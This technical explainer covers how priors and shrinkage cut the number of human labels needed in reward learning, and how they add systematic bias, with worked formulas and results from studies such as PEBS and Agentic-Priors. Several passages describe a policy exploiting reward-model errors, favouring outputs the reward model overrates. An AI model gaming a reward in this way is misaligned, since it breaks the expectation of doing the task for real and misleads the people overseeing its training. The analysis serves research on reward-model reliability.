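# Cutting human feedback with priors in reward learning: what is saved, what bias it brings, and how to check

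## Reward learning, scarce human labels and the idea of borrowing strength

Reward learning trains an AI system on human judgements of its outputs, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People rate or compare outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the AI system is trained to produce outputs that the model scores highly. For language models, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

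Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so designers combine a small number of them with something they already have: other people's judgements, older data, or a language model's guesses. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, and they used it for regional statistics, hospital ratings and clinical trials long before anyone applied it to AI. It gives a steadier estimate from fewer judgements, but the estimate may be consistently biased towards whatever it borrowed from, and an AI system may then be trained on that bias.

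### From labels to a reward model

A label is one judgement made by a human rater. It can be a rating, which gives a number to a single output, or a comparison, which records which of two outputs to the same prompt the rater prefers. Most teams train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information, according to Lambert. Some early projects let raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a plain choice before training. The preferred output need only be better than the other, so both may be wrong.

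A reward model turns these labels into a score for any output, including outputs that no rater has seen. For ratings the task is ordinary prediction: the score should come as close as possible to the number the rater would give. Comparisons contain no such number, so developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B as

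P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. As Lambert points out, only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A reward model of this type can rank two answers to a prompt without containing any information about whether either is good enough.

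To fit the model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to minimise the average of −log P(chosen output preferred) over the labels. The loss for a label is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, but 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

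The formula also shows why a few labels are not enough. If three raters all prefer A to B, the lead that best fits their labels is infinite, because every increase lowers the loss a little further. Something else has to limit the estimate. In practice, much of that limit comes from pretraining, which sets the network's starting parameters, and from the thousands of other pairs that the same parameters have to fit. A modern reward model therefore borrows strength from other data even if nobody designs it to.

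Labels are raters' judgements and should not be treated as facts about quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts them with the answers in a mathematical dataset, because raters work under instructions, time pressure and cultural assumptions, two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The natural target for a reward model is therefore the average judgement that the intended raters would give if the designer could collect unlimited labels.

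### How a policy learns from the score

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring, describes a widely used training step. The policy, which is the AI system being trained, writes several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The survey concerns programs that mark answers right or wrong, but the step works the same way with a learned reward model, and training repeats it across many prompts.

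If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the error before it can affect the policy. Errors that favour some responses over others remain, and they shift the policy towards those responses.

### What a label costs

As of 2026, one human preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10, by Lambert's figures, while the same judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a labelling company costs roughly $500,000 and takes about six weeks, and teams expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Labels on last year's model also lose some of their value, because models differ in how they write and developers want labels on outputs from the current model family.

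Teams that cannot or will not pay for human labels use language-model judges, reward models that others have published, or automatic checks where the task allows them. Another response is to choose the questions put to raters more carefully. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is also motivated by the cost of labels, and proposes an algorithm that picks the pairs most worth showing to a rater.

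Cheap labels can be better than human labels in one respect and worse in another. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. The claim about AI data seems safer than the one about human data, since Lambert also lists human habits, such as favouring flattery and long answers, that pass into the finished model. Still, noise and bias are the right terms for thinking about any substitute for human labels.

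### Prior, shrinkage and the two parts of an error

Here, a case is anything the designer wants to estimate something about, such as a rater, a topic, a group of users or a task. A prior is the assumption the estimate starts from before any label for that case arrives. Its centre is the starting guess, and its strength determines how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from that guess. With no labels, the estimate is the prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) studies this situation in software that has to make recommendations to a user whose choices it has never observed.

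Once a case has labels, its estimate is a weighted average of the estimate from its own labels alone and the prior's centre. The first gets weight w, called the own-data weight, and the centre gets 1 − w. The resulting pull towards the centre is called shrinkage. If the designer estimates the prior's centre and spread from the collection of cases itself, the method is called empirical Bayes.

Two quantities describe how wrong such an estimate tends to be. Sampling variance measures how much it would change if the designer drew a fresh set of labels. Systematic bias is the part of the error that stays the same however often the designer redraws them. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is their sum:

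mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose raters score answers to tax questions from 0 to 100, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and the designer buys four labels. The average of four labels has a variance of 400/4 = 100, so its typical error is 10 points. Labels on other topics suggest a prior centred on 60, and the designer sets w to one half. Whether the prior reduces the error depends on how far the true score is from 60.

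| True average | Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Four labels alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | Half labels, half prior | −5 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | Four labels alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | Half labels, half prior | −15 | 25 | 250 |

If the true average is 70, shrinkage halves the error. Eight labels without a prior would do equally well, so the prior saves four labels. If the true average is 90, the blend is less accurate than two labels alone. In this example, shrinkage reduces the error only when the true average is within about 17 points of the centre.

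The variance falls to 25 whether the prior is nearly right or badly wrong. A designer who redraws the labels and finds that the estimate hardly moves therefore learns that the variance is small, but learns nothing about the bias. More labels would reduce the bias only if w rose with them, as it does under the usual rules, which set w by comparing the labels' sampling variance with the true spread between cases.

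### Noise, sampling error and bias

People often use "noise" for any error in a reward score, which runs together errors that behave quite differently in training.

Some scorers give different verdicts when they repeat a judgement. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models judged the same material repeatedly. On MTBench, a chat benchmark, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise, and a policy cannot learn to provoke errors that are unrelated to what it writes. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

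By contrast, an ordinary reward model, once fitted, gives the same response the same score every time. Part of its error depends on which raters and pairs happened to enter the dataset. A statistician planning the next dataset counts this sampling error as variance, since a refit on fresh labels would produce different errors. But for a policy trained against the fitted model, the error is a fixed part of the score, and the policy can exploit it like any other error. Randomness in the fitting itself has a similar effect. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models trained from different random seeds. They were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data but ranked outputs differently, especially when their pretraining seeds differed.

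At any given number of labels, a prior's bias recurs in every refit. The taxonomy in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes error due to the particular dataset, which vanishes as data grow, from model bias, which persists even with infinite data and perfectly stable training. A prior's bias is usually milder than model bias because it fades if labels accumulate and w rises. *Helping or Herding?* also reports a shared mistake. When one reward model picked the best output, other models from the same pretraining seed overrated that output too.

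Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the difference into algebra. Let each of J automatic judges make an error with a part common to all of them and a part of its own, the parts being independent. The error of their average then has variance

Var(common part) + Var(own part) / J

Averaging ten judges cuts the second term to a tenth but does not change the first, which comes from the error the judges share. Disagreement between the judges measures only the second term. No analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error, because the scores would be the same if the true quality of some responses were higher and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount. Estimating the shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

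Some bias comes from the labels rather than from a prior. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concerns label shifts that arise when raters who share working conditions and exposure all shift in the same direction on certain prompts. A reward model is likely to learn such a shift, and more labels from the same raters would not remove it. Because this bias would exist without any borrowing, it should not be attributed to priors.

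### Exchangeability

A prior built from other cases is a fair starting point for a new case if all the cases are exchangeable. This means that before any labels arrive, the designer knows nothing that suggests how their true values differ, so swapping their names would not change what the designer expects. Twenty raters may differ widely in strictness and still be exchangeable, as long as nobody can tell in advance which ones are strict.

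For preference data, Arcanjo and colleagues state that earlier users' choices make an informative prior for a new user when their preferences and the new user's come from the same population, and when the earlier users performed a comparable task with compatible attributes.

Known differences between people break exchangeability, but the designer can often account for them. If nurses grade medical answers more harshly than the public does, the designer can give nurses a prior with its own centre and assume exchangeability only among nurses. Unrecorded differences are harder to handle, because three labels give little evidence that a case comes from a different population. When a language model supplies the prior, there is no list of earlier cases to compare the new person with, so the designer has to ask whether the text the model learned from covers people like them.

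### The claim in four parts

The objection to saving labels in this way is a chain of four statements:

1. Priors save labels: a designer can reach a given accuracy with fewer human judgements.
2. The designer pays for the saving in systematic bias, which falls on cases far from the prior's centre.
3. The bias matters for safety once a policy trains on the score, because training favours outputs that the reward model overrates.
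4. Oversight has trouble seeing the bias, because common checks measure average accuracy or stability.

Each link could fail even if the others hold. If the true values lie close together, the bias may be too small to matter. If the bias adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, it cancels out in training. A modest number of human labels from well-chosen cases, kept out of training, might be enough to detect the bias.

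An experiment by Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, bears on all four statements. Raj took 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with ratings from 0 to 100, and fitted each rater a personal correction to the reward model's score, shrunk towards the average rater's. This reduced prediction error by 8.58% compared with a single correction for everyone. The shrunken corrections beat the single one from five ratings per rater onwards, whereas unshrunken personal corrections needed twenty to match it. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It was strongest for raters with few ratings, and Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters where unusual views matter to the decision. In a trial of policy training, the uncorrected reward collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the shrunken version held up, the opposite of what we would expect from the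 third statement. Accuracy at picking the preferred output of a pair, which reward-model benchmarks commonly report, was 0.6834 with both the single correction and the shrunken personal ones. The personal corrections almost never reverse the order of two outputs, so this measure did not reflect the gains and losses for individual raters.

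## Choosing what to borrow from

Raj's corrections pulled each rater towards the average rater. A designer could instead take the prior's centre from earlier data on the same person or task, from a language model's guess at what the person wants, or from the pretrained model underneath the reward model. These sources differ in whether anyone can inspect the centre before relying on it and in how a designer can weaken the prior.

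| Source | Where the centre comes from | Can the designer inspect it? | Can the designer weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other raters | The average of the preferences fitted to other people | Yes, if the preferences are coefficients with names; much less if they are directions inside a network | Yes, by assuming that people differ more |
| Earlier data | Past labels from the same person or task | Yes, as long as the old labels survive | Yes, by counting an old label as less than a new one |
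| A language model's statement | Numbers that the model returns on request | The numbers, but not their origin | Yes, because the designer can set the spread |
| The pretrained model | The reward model's starting weights | Only by testing what the model scores highly | Partly, with many labels, another base model or corrections for known biases |

### Other raters

The crudest way to borrow from other raters is to fit one score for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one user prefers formal answers and another casual ones, such a model scores the two styles about equally and suits neither user. Personalised reward models keep the shared score as a centre and add a deviation for each user. According to *PerSPL* (2026), they still have to share information between users because each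 user supplies few comparisons. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which concerns image generation, penalises large deviations and uses one parameter to control how far a user may depart from the group.

*Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) builds this kind of prior in a form that a designer can write down. Its system predicts how much a person will like a photograph. Image-reading models turn each photograph into 390 numbers, and the system represents a person's taste as a list of weights on those numbers. It fits such a list for each of 219 other raters. The average list is the prior's centre, and the variation between lists gives its spread. A constant multiplies the spread, so raising the constant weakens the prior.

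The score is the correlation between the predicted order of unseen photographs and the person's actual order. The prior alone, with no ratings from the person, scored 0.640. Adding ten personal ratings raised this to 0.648, and a hundred raised it to 0.676. A hundred ratings without the prior scored only 0.606, so here the crowd's taste predicted a person's order better than a hundred of their own ratings. For the 50 raters who agreed least with the crowd, the prior alone scored 0.457. Even for them, a hundred ratings gave a higher average score with the prior (0.524) than without it (0.464).

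The spread also limits which kinds of unusual taste the system can learn. A group of 219 raters can differ from its average in at most 218 independent directions, but the model has 391 weights, counting the intercept. The prior allows almost no movement in the remaining directions, and raising the constant does not change that. Someone whose taste differs from the group's in a way that none of the 219 showed will keep getting the group's answer for a very long time. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that the method works least well for such people.

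*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) separates the shared part of a reward model for language-model outputs from the personal part. Setting every personal deviation to zero leaves only the prior's centre. On Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from five countries, this changed accuracy on unseen pairs by 0.07 percentage points, which is within the noise. On PRISM, the dataset that Raj used, a user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's choices no better than another user's did. The method can find strong personal preferences, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% after the researchers added an artificial one to the PRISM data. It could still have missed weaker or differently encoded differences.

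Raj's personal corrections did not improve accuracy on pairs either. A designer who only needs to rank outputs may get most of the benefit of these datasets from the average rater.

The centre is hard to interpret even after it has been isolated. In Eldagla's system, it is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Eldagla tried to interpret it by comparing it with directions for named concepts, derived from contrasting example texts. When a different language model wrote the examples, the concept directions moved by more than the similarities Eldagla was trying to measure.

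### Earlier data from the same person or task

One advantage of old labels is that a designer can trace the prior's centre back to actual judgements. How much they help depends on how often people repeat their choices. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, predict the last three yoghurt purchases of 98 shoppers from their earlier ones. A model that ignores who is shopping picks the right brand 47.6% of the time. Hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each shopper's tastes and shrinks them towards the population's, gets 74.5%. Its accuracy is 62.4% for shoppers with 5 to 10 recorded purchases and 94.9% for those with more than 40. Personal history is far more useful here than in PRISM, probably because people keep buying the same yoghurt, whereas conversations about values rarely present the same choice twice.

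Old data is less useful when the task changes. Jadhav and colleagues took their prior from photographs and applied it to artworks. With ten ratings per person, the photograph prior gave a correlation of 0.430, compared with 0.532 for a prior built from ratings of artworks. The artwork prior reached 0.421 with no personal ratings, so ten ratings did little more than make up for the change of subject. The photograph prior was still much better than none, since ten ratings alone gave 0.265. With a hundred ratings, its advantage over no prior shrank to 0.019.

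Earlier data can also enter through features rather than a stated centre. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains an encoder on recordings from all users to turn a robot's situations and actions into a compact set of numbers. It then freezes the encoder and uses the few available human labels to fit reward models for groups of users on top of it. The recordings contain no judgements, but they determine which differences between actions the reward models can easily detect. A designer can look through the recordings but has no stated centre to check. Weakening this prior would require unfreezing the encoder, which brings back the instability that freezing was meant to avoid.

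### Asking a language model what people want

A designer who has no data on a population can ask a language model about it. But the coefficients of a choice model have no natural scale, so a language model asked only for "the coefficient on travel time" has no units to answer in. Arcanjo and colleagues avoid this problem in Agentic-Priors by asking for trade-offs, in money where possible.

For a survey of Swiss travellers, the language model is given a description of a person, such as a woman aged 39–54 who commutes in second class. It estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for an ordinary train over a proposed high-speed line if both took the same time and cost the same. If the estimate for time is 30 francs an hour, or half a franc a minute, and the coefficient on cost is −1 per franc, then the coefficient on time is −0.5 per minute. The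 system rescales the coefficients so that a price rise of one standard deviation lowers an option's score by 1. The multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, converts the scores into choice probabilities. For credit cards, where the public data disguise the amounts, the language model instead rates each feature from −100 to +100.

These coefficients are the prior's centre. Arcanjo and colleagues set the spread themselves rather than taking it from the language model. They give every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, a value they chose on a separate group of Swiss travellers and then kept for every dataset. With a centre of −1 for price, this allows for people who hardly care about price and for people who care twice as much as the centre implies. Each choice the user makes then updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

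The test covered 100 people from each of seven datasets and used Qwen3-32B, a relatively small open model. The London data record real trips, and the other datasets record choices in surveys. The accuracies below are for predictions made before the system has seen any of the person's choices. The survey prior is a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to everyone outside the test group.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model's prior | Survey prior | Worth in surveyed people (log-loss) |
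|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| New cars, United States | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

The gain in accuracy over an uninformed prior centred at zero ranges from 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, slightly overstate the method's benefit because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there. The advantage also fades quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, it disappeared after a single observed choice.

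The study compared the language model's prior with hierarchical Bayes fitted to surveys of increasing size, to find how many people a survey needed to do better than the language model. By log-loss, the average of −log P for the choices people made, it needed between about 6 and 40. By accuracy, it needed about six at most, except for beer, where it needed about 65. The language model therefore replaces a small survey. Once a survey had 25 people, its centre was at least as good as the language model's on every dataset, by log-loss.

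Most of the value came from knowledge of the task, and little came from the description of the person. Leaving out the personal details lowered accuracy by 15 points in London. But on four of the seven datasets, accuracy was slightly higher without them, although only the credit-card difference was statistically significant. For tasks like those, a personal profile probably won't move the centre towards someone with unusual tastes.

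The spread is a more serious problem. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each answer, and used these ranges as the prior's spread. On the Swiss data, log-loss fell only from 0.883 to 0.842 after six observed choices, compared with 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed spread. They had to widen the stated ranges about 16-fold before log-loss fell as fast. Since a prior's weight depends on the square of its spread, a designer who used the stated ranges would have given the language model's guess roughly 256 times too much weight by this measure. Collecting eight separate answers per person did not solve the problem, because the answers agreed with each other far more than with the user.

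Overconfidence of this kind also occurs outside travel surveys. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven language models estimated population statistics, such as disease rates, with 95% intervals, but the intervals contained the true value only 9–44% of the time. Larger models gave better estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently improve them.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, explain part of the agreement between answers. They asked two language models for regression coefficients and found that the errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two vendors. Averaging twenty answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the language models gave each feature's effect on its own, while the regression needs its effect with the other features held fixed. For example,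 large houses have many rooms, so the number of rooms predicts price well until floor area is added to the regression. The same confusion could easily arise with answer length as a feature, since longer answers also tend to contain more detail.

Even so, the stated centres contain some real knowledge. They improved predictions by 5.8% on New York housing data from after the models' training cutoff, so memorised data cannot explain the gain. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, the models returned centres at or near zero. Across 18 further problems selected by a fixed rule, the stated centre helped on six and hurt on four. Letting the data determine the spread cut the harm from a wrong centre, measured against a weak prior centred on zero, to about a quarter of what it had been.

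If a prior's centre is stated, a designer can at least read it and notice an obvious error. In Arcanjo's tests, an older model, Gemma-3-12B, returned implausibly large sums of money, which anyone who looked at them would have noticed. Its prior had worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on two of the three datasets used to test it. An error of plausible size that every language model shares would be much harder to catch.

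### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

The pretrained model still has an influence, whichever of these sources a designer adds. For example, Eldagla and colleagues estimated their users' shared preferences from the internal features of a reward model built on Llama, Meta's family of language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models, including this one, for values left over from pretraining.

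Their method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier search of this kind compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answers were versions of "Love" for the model built on Google's Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama.

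To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 variants of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. The dictionary covers two groups of values, agency (individual goals and achievement) and communion (relationships with others). On questions about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

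The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already show this split in the probabilities they assign to these words. Christian and colleagues also compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" on the Llama side of every comparison, and the gap tended to grow with model size. They read these leanings from probabilities, which is safer than questioning a pretrained model directly. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three pretrained models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of questions about values, because nobody had yet trained them to answer in that format.

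Comparing published reward models cannot isolate the effect of the base model, because their developers did other things differently too. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it had closed.

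They also tested about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs appeared necessary to mitigate it. At the prices Lambert gives for human labels, that many pairs would cost from $100,000 to more than $1 million.

Two further results suggest that even this may be optimistic. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen- and Llama-based models persisted at 106,000 pairs, and on the 77,000-pair dataset it did not narrow. A striking gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group used a different method, which deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its leanings too, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary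 training would do with as many labels.

The experiments show that reward models trained on identical labels can end up with different values, depending on the starting model. They do not show which starting model is closer to the raters, because they compared reward models only with each other, not with people's answers to the same questions. One-word answers are also a narrow test, although the earlier search found the same qualitative patterns in longer responses.

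### How far starting weights behave like a prior

Training begins at the starting weights, and the labels pull the model away from them. In a simple case this is exactly shrinkage. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, the loss is squared error, and training takes t steps of ordinary gradient descent. Along each principal direction of the data, the trained value is

w × (best fit to the labels) + (1 − w) × (starting value), where w = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

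Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ measures how much information the labels carry about that direction. If ηλ is 0.01, then w is 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.95 after 300. If ηλ is 0.0001, w is only 0.03 after 300 steps. If the labels carry no information about a direction, w stays at zero and the starting value does not change.

The first difference from deliberate shrinkage is how the formula's w is set. In network training, w depends on how long training runs and which comparisons the raters happened to see, and nobody has to consider how wrong the starting point tends to be.

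The analogy is looser still in a real reward model. The added output layer usually begins with random numbers, so the untrained model's scores are meaningless. Pretraining supplies features that make some patterns of scores easier to learn than others. The network is also not a weighted sum of fixed features, so no single w describes it and nobody can read the weight off. An explicit prior with a fixed spread fades as labels accumulate, but the Qwen result gives no sign of fading over the range that Christian and colleagues tested. This may be partly because they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions.

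If more labels are too expensive, a designer can try to remove a known bias afterwards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) average a reward model's internal activations over responses that have some property, such as being long, and subtract the average over responses that lack it. The difference is a direction, which they delete from the activations before the model computes its score. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, with no significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. It worked poorly for flattery and for a tendency to reward text that resembles a particular language model's style. Somebody also has to identify the bias first, so the method would leave in place a value leaning that nobody has thought to look for.

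### A prior that nobody can read

Liu and Zhang tested two methods on the same yoghurt data: hierarchical Bayes, which has a readable prior, and TabPFN, which has an unreadable one. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model trained on millions of synthetic datasets to make predictions from any small table. Given past purchases as examples, it predicts the next purchase without changing its weights.

Both methods combine a shopper's own choices with a prior. With hierarchical Bayes, the analyst can print the population's average tastes and their spread, and can see which way the prior will move a given shopper's estimate. TabPFN's prior exists only in its weights. Its developers have described how they generated the synthetic training data, but that doesn't let a user tell which way the prior will move a particular shopper's estimate. The user also can't set how strongly the prior counts, but can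 supply more examples or fine-tune the weights on data from the population. Liu and Zhang stress that fine-tuning is not Bayesian updating, because it changes the prior without an explicit rule for weighing it against the new data.

TabPFN was still more accurate overall, at 77.2% against 74.5%, and ran 16 times faster. But five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91% of its advantage in log-likelihood, and the two methods were equally accurate for the typical shopper.

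Predictions depend most on the prior for the 31 shoppers with the shortest histories, who had three test purchases each (93 in total). TabPFN predicted 53 of these correctly (57.0%) and hierarchical Bayes 58 (62.4%). Fine-tuning an earlier version of TabPFN on the whole panel raised its accuracy for this group from 52.7% to 64.5%, or 60 correct predictions. The differences between 53, 58 and 60 are too small to give a designer much reason to accept an unreadable prior for people with few labels.

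## Setting how strongly to borrow

Hierarchical Bayes and Raj's corrections both use a formula to set w, the weight that a case's own labels get.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values of the cases have mean m and standard deviation τ (the Greek letter tau). Labels on a single case scatter around its true value with standard deviation σ, so the average of n labels has a sampling variance of V = σ²/n. The shrunken estimate is

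w × (average of the case's labels) + (1 − w) × m

Noise in the labels adds w²V to the squared error. The pull towards the centre adds (1 − w)² times the squared distance between the true value and m, and over all the cases that squared distance averages τ². Therefore

average squared error = w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The error is smallest where its derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w)τ², equals zero. Solving for w gives

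w = τ² / (τ² + V)

and an average squared error of wV. Replacing V with σ²/n turns the weight into n / (n + σ²/τ²), so the prior counts for as much as σ²/τ² extra labels that average exactly m. It is worth more when labels are noisy or the cases are alike.

Suppose a designer wants to score 200 kinds of reply, such as refusals with an explanation or answers with a worked example, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of one kind have a standard deviation of σ = 20, the true averages of the kinds have a standard deviation of τ = 5, and the designer buys four ratings for each kind. Then V is 400/4 = 100, and w is 25/125 = 0.2. The average squared error falls from 100 to 20, so a typical error falls from 10 points to about 4.5. The prior improves each estimate as much as 400/25 = 16 more ratings would, so four ratings with the prior are as accurate as 20 without it. The designer therefore buys 800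 ratings instead of 4,000.

| Labels per kind | w | Average squared error with the prior | Without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | no estimate |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 5 | 6.25 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the centre. Giving all 200 kinds that same score would already bring the average squared error down to 25, and using the four labels on each kind only reduces it further to 20. If a kind's labels average 20 points above the centre, its estimate is just 4 points above. A designer who mainly wants to know how the kinds differ therefore learns rather little from the 800 labels, even though the scores are accurate on average.

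### What James and Stein proved

The formula assumes that the designer knows τ and has the right centre. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can beat separate averages without either assumption, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple way to do it. Take p cases whose label averages y have normally distributed errors with the same known variance V. Choose any centre m in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared distances between the averages and m. The estimate for each case is

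m + (1 − (p − 2)V/S) × (y − m)

With three or more cases, the expected total squared error is lower than that of the plain averages, whatever the true values are.

The bracket is an estimate of w. If the true values scatter around m with standard deviation τ, then S is about p(τ² + V), and (p − 2)V/S is close to V/(τ² + V), which is 1 − w. For the 200 kinds of reply, S would be about 25,000 and the bracket about 0.21. A badly chosen m makes S large and moves the bracket towards 1, so the estimator barely changes the label averages and gains almost no accuracy. If the bracket is negative, replacing it with zero lowers the error further. Designers who compute m from the same averages use p − 3 instead of p − 2 and need at least four cases.

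The guarantee covers only the total error. In the example, the score for a kind of reply more than about 12 points from the centre would be better estimated from its own four labels alone. The guarantee also holds when the cases are unrelated, as in a well-known illustration that combines the speed of light, tea consumption in Taiwan and the weight of hogs in Montana. But few people would accept a worse estimate of the speed of light in return for a better one for hogs. A designer who shrinks scores for kinds of reply accepts the same sort of trade, perhaps between medical refusals and greetings, and has to decide whether total error is the right thing to minimise.

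Real raters also give different numbers of labels, so V differs between them and the theorem no longer applies in this form. The formula for w still gives each rater a suitable weight, but only if the true values scatter with standard deviation τ and raters with few labels do not differ systematically from the rest.

### Getting the spread wrong

Designers usually estimate τ from the label averages. In the example, the averages of the 200 kinds have a variance of about 125, and subtracting the 100 due to label noise leaves τ² = 25. If the values are normally distributed, this estimate has a standard error of about 12.5, so w could easily fall anywhere between 0.11 and 0.27. This uncertainty hardly matters, because the average squared error stays below 21 throughout that range. With only 20 kinds, the standard error is about 41, and the subtraction gives a negative number roughly three times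 in ten. Designers then usually set τ to zero, which gives every kind the same score.

Larger mistakes do matter, and their cost depends on the direction. The table gives the average squared error with four labels per kind.

| τ that the designer assumes | w | Error if the true τ is 5 | Error if the true τ is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 225 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 20 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 31 | 81 |
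| 15 | 0.69 | 50 | 69 |
| No prior | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If the assumed spread is too large, the prior saves fewer labels than it could, but the average error is never higher than with the labels alone, provided the prior's centre is right. Assuming too small a spread is more harmful, because it can push the error above that level. The ranges that Arcanjo and colleagues got from a language model were too narrow in this way and had to be widened 16-fold.

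Label noise is also easy to misjudge. If one person gives all four ratings of a kind, the ratings share that person's harshness, and V is larger than σ²/4. Subtracting only σ²/4 then leaves the shared error in the estimated difference between kinds, so w comes out too high.

### PEBS, a correction for each rater

Raj's method, PEBS, applies the formula to the way people use a rating scale. One rater may keep to scores between 50 and 70 while another uses the whole range. PEBS describes each rater by a straight line,

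rating = slope × reward-model score + offset + noise

and shrinks the slope and the offset separately:

1. Fit a line to each rater's ratings by least squares.
2. Compute the sampling variance of each slope, V = σ²/(n × the variance of the reward-model scores for the outputs that this rater saw).
3. Estimate τ² as the variance of the fitted slopes minus the average V, or zero if the result is negative.
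4. Average the slopes to get the centre, giving more weight to the precise ones, and shrink each slope with w = τ²/(τ² + V).
5. Do the same for the offsets.

The reward model does not change. For PRISM, Raj used one built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on PRISM preferences. The raters' offsets had an estimated standard deviation of about 10.8 points, and the noise in a single rating was about 23.5 points. By the formula, the prior on the offset is worth about five ratings, compared with 16 in the running example. The own-data weight for the offset is about 0.56 for a rater with six ratings, the fewest in the data, and 0.97 for one with 144, the most.

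| Correction to the reward model's score | Prediction error (points) | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| A separate line, shrunk | 23.33 | −8.58% |

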